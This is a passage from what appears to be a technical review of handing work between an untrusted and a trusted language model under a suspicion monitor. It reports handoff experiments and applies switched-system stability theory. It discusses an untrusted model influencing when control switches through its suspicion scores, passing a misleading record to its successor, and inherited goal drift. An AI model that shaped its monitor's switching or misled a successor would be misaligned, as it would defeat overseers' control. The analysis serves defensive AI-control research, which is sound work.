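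The decision module also has to measure the state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state, and warn that reconstructing hidden parts from past readings is error-prone. Known measurement errors are easier to handle. When Sheikhi and colleagues tested robots with uncertain positions and speeds, they checked every path consistent with the readings. The check took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, but the range of possible positions widened with each step of the plan, so fewer plans pass.

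Finally, the backup has to be competent in the states where it takes over. The autopilot in the driving tests was not competent on the suburban route, and the hand-over rule could not make up for that. A backup may also protect against only one danger. Turning off the insulin pump prevents blood sugar from falling too low but can't correct blood sugar that is too high, and the artificial pancreas' recoverable region covers only the first risk. In the billing job, the equivalent region would be the set of half-finished migrations that the trusted model could always complete or undo, though it may not be possible to identify that set.

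## What is lost when one language model takes over another's work?

The rover's backup needs only a few numbers, such as its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. But a language model that takes over a coding job inherits edited files and often a long record of what the previous model read, tried and concluded. If it receives this record, it may copy mistakes from it, and if it doesn't, it lacks that information.

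Several recent experiments measure how much is lost when one model takes over another's work. In nearly all of them, the researchers chose the weaker model because it was cheap, not because they trusted it more, and they switched models only once per run. These experiments therefore cannot show whether repeated switching would lead to oscillation.

### One switch in the middle of a coding task

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment. It used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, with tests that check each solution. The experiment paired Claude Opus 4.7 with the weaker Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. One model in the pair started each task and the other finished it. A strong-to-weak switch corresponds to a hand-over, and a weak-to-strong switch to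 a hand-back.

Ganz and colleagues fixed seven switch points in advance, based on how many steps the starting model usually took on tasks of similar difficulty. On medium tasks, Haiku stopped after 35 to 66 steps and Opus after 8 to 23. The second model always inherited the edited files. It also received one of the following:

- the full record of messages, commands and outputs
- a summary by the outgoing model
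- a summary that the incoming model wrote after reading the full record
- no record, only a note that another agent had worked on the task

Testing both directions of the switch, and each model working alone, took 58,000 runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The figure in brackets is the share of the strong model's advantage that the pair kept, where 0% means the pair did no better than the weak model alone and 100% means it matched the strong model.

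| | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 54.6 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| Strong model alone | 75.8 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 83.7 |
| Full record | 65.6 (50%) | 81.0 (79%) | 69.2 (47%) | 67.5 (36%) |
| Outgoing model's summary | 66.8 (56%) | 79.8 (72%) | 71.8 (60%) | 68.8 (40%) |
| Incoming model's summary | 63.7 (42%) | 80.4 (75%) | 69.6 (49%) | 68.8 (40%) |
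| No record | 60.9 (28%) | 75.4 (53%) | 72.4 (64%) | 79.7 (84%) |

The single-model scores differ between directions because each column covers only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.

The weak-to-strong results are surprisingly poor, since the strong model had the rest of the task to fix mistakes. Opus solved 69.2% of the tasks when it took over with Haiku's full record, but 79.2% when it worked alone from the start. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting would also have cost less, at $0.90 per task (including the abandoned steps) instead of $1.61. For GPT, restarting would have cost more than continuing, at $0.51 instead of $0.36, but would have solved 16 percentage points more of the tasks.

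Compared with passing on the full record, dropping it raised the strong receiver's success rate by 3.1 percentage points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT, but lowered the weak receiver's by 4.7 and 5.6 points, respectively. All four differences were statistically clear, although each task ran only once in each arrangement.

### Why the record helps a weak model and hurts a strong one

Opus's edits alone raised Haiku's success rate from 54.6% to 60.9%, and its record added another 4.7 points. Sol's edits alone raised Luna's rate by 11.8 points, and its record added another 5.6. Without the record, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as with Sol's. They were probably rediscovering what the strong model had found.

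A strong model can rediscover most of what it needs from the files and the tests, so it has less to gain from the record of a weak model's work. That record also contains wrong guesses and dead ends, which may anchor the strong model to a bad approach. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) restarts the strong model from the original task for this reason.

Another possibility is that the strong model mistakes the record for its own work, since the full-record runs included no notice that the model had changed. When Ganz and colleagues added one, Opus's success rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, while removing the record raised it to 72.1%. This mistake therefore explains at most part of the loss. The researchers did not test which parts of the record caused the rest, so anchoring remains a plausible but unproven explanation.

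Even without the record, Opus's solve rate was 6.8 points lower than when it worked alone, and Sol's was 4.0 points lower. The weak model's edits are the most likely reason.

In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry with other models. Working alone on the long programming tasks in the DeepSWE test, the weaker Qwen3.8-27B solved 29.2% and the stronger Kimi K3 solved 73.5%. When Kimi did roughly the first 30% of the work and Qwen finished with the full record in its context, they solved 69.9%. When Qwen started and Kimi finished, they solved only 47.8%.

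Putting the record in a log file, which the receiver could consult as needed, raised Kimi's result to 62.0% but lowered Qwen's to 56.6%. However, when Qwen took over from GPT-5.6 Sol at the same stage, it did slightly better with the log file. This may be because Sol does not expose its full reasoning, so the record showed what Sol had done but not always why.

### Timing

The longer a weak model works before a strong one takes over, the more mistakes it can leave behind. With the full record, Opus recovered 57% of its advantage at the three earliest switch points but 39% at the four latest, and Sol's share fell from 44% to 30%. When the strong model worked first, later switches raised Haiku's share from 35% to 61% but made little difference to Luna's.

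*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) studied switches from a weak model to a strong one in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. On 75 tasks that the weak model had failed, the strong model succeeded 56 times when it took control three actions before a recommended switch point, 52 times when it took control at that point, and 47 times when it took control three actions after it. In a separate check on 50 tasks, timing had almost no effect.

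When a weak model takes over, the strong model's progress matters more than the number of steps it has taken. In *AgentBaton*, Qwen tended to succeed once the strong model had produced a working draft, tested it and narrowed the remaining work to a small repair or check. In one task, Qwen failed when it took over before the strong model, Sol, had fixed the handling of file names with spaces, but succeeded when it took over afterwards. Switching when a trained detector found such a moment produced better results than switching after a fixed number of steps, with success rates of 72.6% and 69.9% respectively when Kimi was the strong model.

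A monitor triggers a hand-over when it detects suspicious behaviour, whereas these experiments timed hand-overs for other reasons. In the billing job, the hand-over comes at step 41, midway through an untested change to permissions. Switching models at such a point could lose more than the experiments suggest.

### Tasks where the asymmetry reverses

SWE-bench fully specifies each coding task from the start, but Ganz and colleagues also tested 535 tasks in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time. With the full record, the Claude pair kept 86% of the strong model's advantage when Opus finished the task and 31% when Haiku did. Neither model could solve the whole task until the last requirement arrived, so the model in charge at the end mattered most.

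On 200 difficult web-research questions, the GPT pair kept 95.8% when Sol took over from Luna and 56.7% when Luna took over from Sol. Luna's early searches helped Sol, which needed about 30 steps after taking over instead of the 33 it took from scratch.

So the coding results do not mean that a weak model is always the better choice to take over. A hand-over may be especially harmful if important requirements arrive after it, because the weaker model then has to deal with them. The pair can even do worse than the weak model alone. Of 105 tasks that involved choosing the right software functions to call, Luna solved 77 by itself but 72 when it took over from Sol halfway, though this difference could be due to chance.

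### The effect of a single turn

Switching models can affect the result even if the second model writes only one message. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in every combination. One model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, which another model wrote. They compared this with the second model writing every reply.

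Each combination ran on 200 conversations from each of two tests. In Multi-IF, instructions accumulate over three turns and the score depends on satisfying all of them. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and only the last answer is scored.

Having another model write the earlier turns changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points on Multi-IF, and by up to about 4 points in either direction on CoQA. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed statistically significant effects on Multi-IF and 16 did on CoQA. Chance alone would produce about four on each.

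Most of the clear effects on Multi-IF were improvements. GPT-5-nano gained 13 points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, though part of this gain may reflect Sonnet's better handling of the earlier instructions. Sonnet lost 3.5 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano, but this could be chance.

CoQA is a cleaner test of the switch because the model taking over can still see the whole passage. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 4.5 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano. Khraishi and colleagues think models that take over sometimes stay consistent with earlier answers instead of checking the passage again.

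They also split the effect of model A on model B into three parts:

effect ≈ overall average + influence of A + susceptibility of B

Influence measures how much a model's earlier turns help or harm whichever model follows. Susceptibility measures how much a model gains or loses by following another, with positive values meaning a gain. The sum of the two explained about 70% of the variation between pairs of models on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

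A model's influence on one test predicted its influence on the other fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6, but the correlation for susceptibility was only about 0.2. A company therefore could not assume that a trusted model that takes over well in one kind of job will do so in another.

### Recovering from bad reasoning and using good reasoning

A model that takes over another's work has to ignore its predecessor's mistakes and build on what was right. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested these two abilities separately in 15 openly available models.

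For the first, they chose problems that the models could solve reliably. They cut off a model's reasoning, inserted part of its reasoning about a different problem and let the model continue. On problems that all the models had solved every time, the average success rate fell to 74.9% in maths and 59.1% in coding.

Stronger models were often worse at recovering from distraction. AM-Thinking-32B had the best maths score when undisturbed but recovered only 33.4% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The distraction was an unrelated problem, which is cruder than a weaker model's plausible mistakes, so these rates may not apply to a real hand-back. They are still a reason not to choose the receiving model by its ordinary test scores.

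The distraction did the most harm at the beginning of the model's reasoning, before it had restated the problem. When Li and Goyal left the first paragraph of reasoning in place, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, also improved recovery in two small models they tested.

In the test of the second ability, each model retried problems it had failed at least seven times out of eight, this time starting from the opening part of a stronger model's correct reasoning. On a shared set of maths problems, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time.

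This seems to conflict with the coding experiments, where weak receivers made large gains. The results probably differ because of how much of the hard work remained at the handoff. A weak coding model may receive a nearly finished program and its test results, while the models in the maths test still had to complete an argument that was too hard for them.

### Rediscovery and undone work

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much effort a takeover requires. They interrupted Qwen3.6-27B on 75 SWE-bench tasks at up to three points, such as after its first edit or first test result, which gave 181 unfinished jobs. Qwen itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B then continued each job with the files alone, the full record, a written summary or structured notes.

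Compared with the files alone, any kind of record reduced the median number of logged actions and outputs by 20% to 59%, and the text the successor had to process by 42% to 63%. The effect on success was smaller, with the full record raising the share of tasks solved by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Summaries and structured notes produced a clear gain only for Devstral.

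Qwen benefited even though it was continuing the same model's work. A switch can therefore lose something simply because the successor doesn't remember the earlier work, as well as because the two models work differently.

In 61 of the jobs, the files already contained a correct solution when the successor took over. Devstral broke 14 of these solutions when it had only the files, but just one when it had a written summary. Similarly, the trusted model in the billing job restores the old code layout because it has no information about why the untrusted model changed it.

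But a record can also mislead. Some summaries left out an important test command or warning. Some successors trusted a mistaken interpretation instead of checking the files, even though all of them had been told to treat the record as historical notes, "not ground truth".

Dropping the record completely is risky even for a strong receiver if the earlier work included commitments. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models 739 artificial tasks that tested whether they kept to earlier decisions, used updated facts and avoided repeating completed operations. All six did best with the full history. GPT-5.4 scored 94.5 out of 100 with the full history, 92.8 with a structured summary and 89.7 with only the most recent part. In the billing job, the dropped history could include the reason to keep the old table until the end of the month.

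### More than one switch

None of the experiments above returns control to the first model. In a hand-back, the untrusted model would resume its unfinished work after the trusted model had changed it. It might recognise its earlier plan and continue efficiently, or it might undo the changes. The loss at each switch could act as a jump factor, but an experiment with one switch cannot show whether later losses would be larger or smaller.

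The nearest measured case is *MTRouter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which chose among six models at every turn to save money. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, choosing at random scored 21.7, compared with 48.4 for GPT-5 alone and an average of 16.2 for the six models working alone. Constant switching need not explain the gap with GPT-5, since most of the other models were much weaker.

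A router trained to predict which model would do best scored 53.8, higher than any single model. It also switched less often than Router-R1, an earlier router that scored 42.1. Fewer switches may have helped, but the routers also differed in how they chose models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of switching.

Li, Jiang and colleagues compared this kind of turn-by-turn routing with their method of switching once, from a strong model to a weak one. In four comparisons, the single switch solved at least as many tasks and cost 47% to 87% less. They argue that with frequent switching, errors could build up and the strong model would have to repair them repeatedly. They did not track errors from one switch to the next, so this is an inference from their single-switch results.

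### A record written by the untrusted model

When control switches, the record that helps the weaker model was produced by the untrusted model that the monitor has just flagged, so it may be misleading. The coding experiments measured the record's benefits but not this risk, on the assumption that the first model was trying to do the task.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models drift from their goal when they take over from a model that has already drifted. In a simulated trading job, models were told to maximise profit, but messages during the job urged them to pursue environmental goals instead. Working alone, recent models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. When they continued from the record of GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had drifted, several of them drifted too. Across different versions of the trading test, only GPT-5.1 consistently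 resisted drifting.

A trusted model might therefore behave well on its own but continue in the wrong direction after a hand-over. GPT-4o-mini was weaker than the models that took over from it and was not trying to mislead them, so the size of this risk with a stronger, untrusted model is unknown.

A company could withhold the record from the trusted model, but doing so lowered the weak models' performance by about 5 percentage points in experiments by Ganz and colleagues. The trusted model would still inherit the untrusted model's edits. Having the trusted model write its own summary would not remove the risk, because it would first have to read the full record.

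## Do the stability results apply to language-model tasks?

The dwell-time theorems cover systems that equations can describe. Applying them to a pair of language models would require a measurable state, a fixed target, steady progress towards it under each model, a limit on the damage from each switch, and a run long enough for long-term trends to matter. Robot control comes closest to meeting these conditions.

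| | Coding task | Conversation | Robot run by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Partly, through tests | Only through rough proxies | Yes for the machine, partly for its task |
| Fixed target | Only if the requirements stay the same | Rarely | Yes, between instructions |
| Steady progress in each mode | Not in the long jobs studied so far | Drift levels off, but above zero | Yes for a proven motor controller, unknown for the model |
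| Limited damage at each switch | Unknown | Unknown | Calculable for motor controllers, unknown for the model's plans |
| Endless run | Rarely | Rarely | Often |

### Two views of the theory

Eslami and Yu argue that an AI agent creates a switched system when it can choose between controllers or tools while running. Limits on switching would then matter as much as they do for any other machine. But their theorems are about an AI agent choosing how to control a physical system to bring it to its target. They also include a term for ambiguity in language in their equations, but set it to zero and leave it for later work.

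Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, is more sceptical. The paper studies loops in which a model repeatedly transforms its own text. Classical stability theorems require conditions such as a limit on how much a small change in the input can alter the output, and Tacheny argues that nobody can verify these conditions for text. The paper therefore describes behaviour only over a finite number of rounds and makes no claims about the long run.

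Text doesn't have to change smoothly for the dwell-time condition to apply, because the condition needs only a decay rate and a jump factor. But it is hard to show that both limits hold in every state the job could reach. An engineer can prove it for a system with known equations, but can only test examples with a language model.

### Finding something to measure

For code, the obvious measure is the number of failing tests. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this measure in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They gave coding agents sequences of three maintenance tasks and ran each later task twice, once on the agent's own earlier work and once on the human developers' version. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. This disadvantage disappeared when the inherited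 code passed all earlier tests and the next task still needed doing.

Test results may miss some of the decay in code, though. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents extended their own programs over three to eight rounds. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Pan and colleagues found no harm from untidy code that passed its tests, but their typical task needed only 17 changed lines, so the harm might appear only in longer jobs.

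Operators also can't see all the defects. Both experiments used hidden tests, but an operator has only the tests that someone has already written, and asking a model to look for the remaining mistakes doesn't help much. In Cuadron and Gupta (2026), *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, models that reviewed finished code were only 53% accurate at judging whether it worked.

For conversations, whether a loop looks stable can depend on the measure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row. The wording settled into a two-step cycle, with each version resembling the one two rounds earlier. The cycle persisted when four different models took turns, but switching didn't cause it, since each model also oscillated alone. Tacheny compared the meaning of successive paraphrases instead of their wording and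 found that they settled down, though neither measure assesses the quality of the text.

A robot's sensors can measure its position and speed directly, but it is harder to quantify whether the robot has tidied a kitchen properly. The robot's task resembles a coding task in that respect.

### A target that stays put

The billing job has a fairly fixed target, since the company wants the same software to work on a new database. Many coding jobs have targets that change. For example, Orlanski and colleagues changed the specification in every round, so a program that was finished in one round was incomplete in the next.

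Even a fixed specification allows many correct programs. Stability theory can treat a whole set of states as the target, but the measure must then be zero for every acceptable program. In the billing job, both the old code layout and the new one could be acceptable, but the two models still undo each other's work because each is working toward a different layout.

A conversation has no natural zero point. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 as the target. They gave it the same conversation and the user's original goal, then measured how far the tested model's next-word predictions differed from GPT-4.1's. A model could score badly on this measure by giving a better answer than GPT-4.1.

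In robotics, a language model often sets the targets that a conventional controller follows. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) reviews systems in which the language model chooses goals or settings every few seconds or minutes, while the controller adjusts the motors every few milliseconds. The controller usually has plenty of time to settle before the next instruction, so the language model's slowness effectively creates a dwell time without anyone having to add one.

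### Steady progress under each model

The evidence from coding is discouraging. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, where each request built on the code left by the previous one. The agents received no feedback from the hidden tests and started each request in a fresh conversation. They completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of whole chains.

The number of defects tended to grow. Agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of failing tests, and in 23% to 43% of attempts they broke a test that had passed. Existing defects also led to new ones. Claude Opus 5 failed 4% of requests when no earlier request in the chain had failed, 8% after one failure, 14% after two and 39% after three or more. Part of this rise could be because some chains were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the developers' code.

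Pan and colleagues also found that failures persisted. When an agent inherited code that already failed earlier tests, only 1.9% of tasks ended with all tests passing. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to write better code, the agents started with cleaner programs, but these deteriorated just as fast.

If the measure grows under both models, the dwell-time condition cannot guarantee stability, however long each model stays in control. But these experiments kept adding requests and didn't ask the agents to fix old failures. An agent that works towards one fixed goal and can see its failing tests may well make steady progress. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, telling Opus 5.5 that its work had failed raised the share of failing tests it repaired by the next request from 30% to 60%.

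Conversations seem to drift up to a point and then stop. In Dongre and colleagues' tests, the gap between the tested models and GPT-4.1 levelled off, and reminding the models of the goal lowered it. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. They inferred a restoring force because the gap tended to shrink after it had been large. Random variation around a constant level would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that anything pulls the conversation back. The conversations lasted only about 8 to 10 turns, and the models were small or old by current standards.

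In robots, the motor controller provides steady progress. Du and Chan offer a template for the whole system. If the motor controller can absorb any limited disturbance, and the language model's errors are limited, the robot should stay within some distance of its target. They stress that this is not a theorem, because nobody can yet put a reliable limit on the language model's errors. The guarantee also weakens as the model gets more direct control of the motors, and it essentially vanishes when the model controls them directly.

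### Damage at a switch

The hand-over experiments in the last section don't provide a jump factor, because Ganz et al. and other researchers recorded only whether the finished work passed after a single switch.

A jump *factor* is a poor fit for code. Multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so the theory assumes that switching does no harm once the work is perfect. Yet in KC and Budathoki's experiment, Devstral broke some solutions that were already correct. A more realistic assumption would be that each switch adds a certain number of defects as well as multiplying the existing ones. A dwell time could then guarantee only that defects stay below some level.

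An engineer can calculate the jump factor for a robot's motor controllers from their Lyapunov functions. But Du and Chan report that the stability of robots that use a language model to trigger mode changes remains "largely unanalyzed".

### A borrowed formula

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a book by an engineer at IBM France, applies the theory to company computer systems run by many AI agents. It proposes a design called AAM/5C and reports no measurements. One risk it describes is that agents may keep reacting to one another. For example, a security agent mistakes a surge of customers for an attack and blocks them. Another agent detects the drop in traffic and shuts down servers. When the security agent lets the customers back in, too few servers are left to handle them.

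Goujon's remedy is hysteresis, which lets an agent reverse a decision only if the reversal improves its objective by at least a fraction h. To estimate the resulting spacing between switches, Goujon borrows ln(1 + h) / (fm), the formula for supervisors that compare controllers by ratio.

With eight modes (m), a fading rate (f) of 0.001 per second and h = 10%, the minimum time is about 12 seconds. Goujon suggests trying minimum times of 30 seconds to 5 minutes in finance, but points out that 5 minutes would require h to be about 1,000% with the other values unchanged.

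The formula assumes a linear machine with limited noise, and Goujon writes that "nothing establishes" these assumptions for an AI agent. The book therefore treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a proof.

Even that may be too generous. The 12-second figure depends on the chosen fading rate, and a rate ten times smaller would give two minutes. The formula also estimates the time there will be between switches, but the operator needs to know the minimum time required. That minimum depends on how quickly each agent makes progress and how much damage each switch does, which Goujon leaves to be estimated case by case.

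The qualitative advice depends less on these numbers. Goujon warns that a correction based on old information can itself cause an oscillation, so waiting longer isn't always safer. The book also applies a minimum time to rule changes that give agents more freedom, but restrictions take effect immediately.

### A model with invented numbers

To illustrate what the theory could offer, suppose its assumptions held and the measure were the number of unresolved defects. In this hypothetical example, the strong model removes 10% of the defects at each step, the weak model removes 3%, and every switch adds 15%.

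If each model stays for k steps, a full cycle multiplies the number of defects by (0.9 × 0.97)^k × 1.15². With stays of two steps this is 1.008, so the defects slowly grow. With stays of three steps it is 0.88, so equal stays must last at least three steps for the number to fall. In three steps, the weak model removes fewer defects than a switch adds, but the strong model removes enough to make up the difference. If every stay had to make up for its own switch, the weak model would have to stay for at least five steps and the strong one for at least two.

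Now suppose the strong model adds 5% more defects at each step. After five steps there are 28% more defects, and the hand-over and hand-back bring the total increase to 69%. The weak model needs 18 steps to undo this, eight for the strong model's damage and the rest for the two switches. If it removed only 2% per step, it would need 26 steps.

The example leaves out the most interesting cause of instability because both models reduce the same measure. Without the 15% penalty, no pattern of switching could do any harm. The example therefore can't represent the matrices A0 and A1, or two models that keep undoing each other's code layout.

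The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose each switch adds two defects, however many there already are, and both models again remove defects at the original rates. The number of defects then stays bounded however short the stays are, so there is no minimum stay for stability. Longer stays still lower the peak in each cycle, which eventually settles at about 31 defects with stays of one step, 11 with stays of three steps, and 5 with stays of ten.

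### Replacing the invented numbers

Researchers could measure most of these quantities by combining two existing experiments. Cuadron and Gupta already use hidden tests to count failures after every request, and Pan and colleagues' paired runs show how to compare the same task from two starting points. To measure how many extra defects a switch causes, researchers could copy a half-finished job, let the same model continue one copy, and give the other copy to a different model. They would then compare the defects in the two copies over the next few steps and subtract the difference expected from the two models' usual defect rates.

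They would have to repeat this at different levels of damage to find out whether a switch adds a percentage or a fixed number. They would also need runs with many switches. The feedback should match what the models would receive in real use, because a single message changed the repair rate so much.

The theorems' guarantee depends on the slowest progress and the worst switch, so averages would still not provide it. A few hundred test runs could easily miss a rare hand-over that deletes a database. A simple count of defects would also treat a misspelled label and a security hole as equal, so someone would have to decide how much each defect matters.

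### Short tasks

Stability describes how a run behaves if it goes on long enough, but many language-model tasks end well before that. Suppose a job starts with 100 defects and lasts 12 steps, with the original illustrative rates and the 15% penalty. In every row with a switch, each model runs for six steps.

| Arrangement | Switches | Defects at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 0 | 28 |
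| One hand-over halfway | 1 | 51 |
| Stays of three steps | 3 | 67 |
| Weak model alone | 0 | 69 |
| Stays of two steps | 5 | 89 |
| Stays of one step | 11 | 206 |

When control stays with a model for three steps before switching, the system is stable but does barely better than using the weak model throughout. It becomes unstable if control switches after two steps, but the job still ends with fewer defects than it started with. For a job this short, the operator needs to know the total loss, which depends on how many steps each model gets and how many times control switches.

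We can use the same calculation to work out when it is worth returning control to the strong model. If the strong model will soon lose control again, returning control to it requires two switches, and it needs at least four steps to do better than the weak model would have done in the same time. If the task will end before another switch, two steps are enough.

Some harm is permanent. If the script at step 41 of the billing job exposed the customer records, later work could not make them private again. A proof that the number of defects returns to zero would give no bound on this kind of harm.

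## What if the untrusted model can influence the timing of switches?

In the billing job, control switches when the suspicion score crosses a threshold, and the score depends on what the untrusted model has just proposed. The untrusted model's behaviour therefore helps determine when it loses control. It also affects when the untrusted model gets control back, because the trusted model's next actions depend on the state the untrusted model leaves behind. This is true whether or not the untrusted model has any aim of its own.

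The same amount of time in each mode can have very different effects, depending on when the switches happen. Suppose the matrices A0 and A1 from earlier each run for six steps. If each runs in a single block, the state ends at no more than 14% of its starting size. If they alternate, it can grow more than 8,000-fold. An engineer could measure how often switches happen and design for typical timing if they were outside events, like equipment faults. But when the timing depends on one of the controllers, a switching rate measured on ordinary jobs is a poor guide. The cautious approach is to assume nothing about the timing and work out the worst effect any switching signal could have.

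### The worst case over all switching signals

A system is stable under arbitrary switching if the same decay rate and the same limit on temporary growth hold for every possible switching signal. Shorten and colleagues use this definition in their review. One way to prove that a system meets it is to find a common Lyapunov function.

The joint spectral radius measures the worst case as a growth factor per step. For two matrices, the calculation is as follows:

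1. List every possible order of k steps. There are 2^k of them.
2. Multiply the matrices in each order and find the norm of the product, which is the most it can enlarge any state.
3. Take the largest of these norms, and then its kth root, to get a growth factor per step.
4. Repeat with larger values of k. The result settles at the joint spectral radius.

The system is stable under arbitrary switching if and only if this number is below 1 (Ninite and Jungers, 2026, *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates*). Step 3 gives an upper bound on it for any k. Any single switching order gives a lower bound, because the switches could repeat in that order forever.

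Neither A0 nor A1 can enlarge a state by more than a factor of 2.118 in one step, so the joint spectral radius is at most 2.118. Repeating A0 then A1 multiplies the state by about 4.486 per pair, or 2.118 per step, so the joint spectral radius is also at least 2.118. It therefore equals 2.118, and no switching order is worse than strict alternation. If the 2 in each matrix were any positive number below 0.75, the joint spectral radius would be below 1 and no switching order could cause instability.

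A minimum stay rules out the worst switching orders. The constrained joint spectral radius counts only the permitted orders. For A0 and A1, it is 1.001 with a minimum stay of four steps and 0.911 with five, which agrees with the five-step minimum found earlier. A value below 1 guarantees stability for every timing that respects the minimum stay, even if one controller influences the timing.

### What an algorithm cannot decide

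No general test can determine whether the worst case is safe. *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of matrices with rational entries, whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis start their proof with a machine that moves at random between a few states as it reads a string of letters. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can always tell whether some string gives such a machine more than a given probability, say 0.5, of finishing in an accepting state. The proof turns each letter into a matrix and adds another matrix that restarts the machine if it has accepted and divides the probability of acceptance by 0.5. If some string leads to acceptance with probability 0.6, that string followed by a restart multiplies the state by 1.2, and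 repeating it makes the state grow without limit. If no string does better than 0.5, no order of the matrices produces unlimited growth. An algorithm that could always detect unlimited growth would therefore solve the problem about strings, so no such algorithm exists. The last step combines all the matrices into two larger ones.

The hard case is a joint spectral radius of exactly 1. If it is above or below 1, an engineer who calculates both bounds for longer and longer orders will eventually find out which. But the number of orders doubles with each extra step, and no algorithm can always tell in advance how long the orders must be to find the exact worst case. Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether an algorithm could decide if the radius is strictly below 1, which is the condition for stability.

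Testing only repeating patterns can also miss a borderline case. *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable* (Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov) proves that there are pairs of 2×2 matrices for which every repeating pattern brings the state to zero but some non-repeating pattern does not. Such a pair must have a joint spectral radius of exactly 1. If the radius were above 1, some repeating pattern would also make the state grow.

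A fixed switching rule doesn't avoid the problem. Blondel and Tsitsiklis also considered systems that use one matrix when a weighted sum of the state is zero or more and another when it is negative. Their construction adds two variables to the state, and the sign of the ratio between them determines which matrix acts. Each step doubles the ratio, then subtracts 1 if it was zero or more and adds 1 if it was negative. Starting from 0.3, the ratio becomes −0.4, 0.2, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, so the matrices act in the order first, second, first, second, second, first. With the right starting ratio, this rule can produce any order. It is therefore also undecidable whether such a system stays bounded from every starting state.

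*The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) extends undecidability results to model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and then replans. It also describes an earlier result by Korda for linear systems controlled by small neural networks.

### Practical bounds

Engineers can still settle many particular cases. *Stability of discrete-time switching systems with constrained switching sequences* (Philippe, Essick and colleagues, 2015) shows how to calculate the constrained joint spectral radius to any chosen accuracy. For a system whose state consists of two numbers, a basic check gives an upper bound that is at most 41% too high. Checking seven steps at a time gives a bound that is at most about 5% too high, but involves many more sequences. Sometimes the calculation also identifies the worst switching pattern, and the bound is then exact.

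Ninite and Jungers reduce the work by adding detail only where it might improve the bound. Their method outperformed existing ones on all the difficult cases they tested. But all these methods need the matrices, and nobody has an equivalent description of two language models working on billing software.

### Limits on disruptions

Even a modest restriction on switching can make an unstable system stable. Philippe and colleagues studied a machine whose controller has two parts, either of which can fail at any step. If failures can happen in any order, the joint spectral radius is between 1.134 and 1.167, according to *Approximation of The Constrained Joint Spectral Radius via Algebraic Lifting* (2018), so the machine can become unstable. If the same part never fails twice in a row, the constrained joint spectral radius is about 0.975, so the machine is stable whatever the timing of the failures.

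De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, applied this idea to deliberate disruption. In their setting, a controller sends commands to a machine over a network, and an attacker sometimes blocks all communication. The machine meanwhile keeps using the last command it received. Engineers often model lost messages as random, but De Persis and Tesi argue that this is hard to justify with an attacker. They therefore make no assumption about the attacker's strategy or knowledge and set only two limits:

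- In any period of length L, the number of disruptions is at most η + L/τD.
- In any period of length L, their total duration is at most κ + L/T.

The first is an average dwell-time condition, with η allowing for bursts. The second limits the long-run share of time under disruption to 1/T, with an allowance κ. The machine is stable if

Δ/τD + 1/T < ω1 / (ω1 + ω2)

where ω1 is the rate at which the Lyapunov function shrinks when communication works, and ω2 is a limit on how fast it can grow when communication fails. Δ is the longest wait between attempts to communicate during a disruption. It matters because the controller may not notice immediately that the network is working again, so each disruption can last up to Δ longer than the attack itself.

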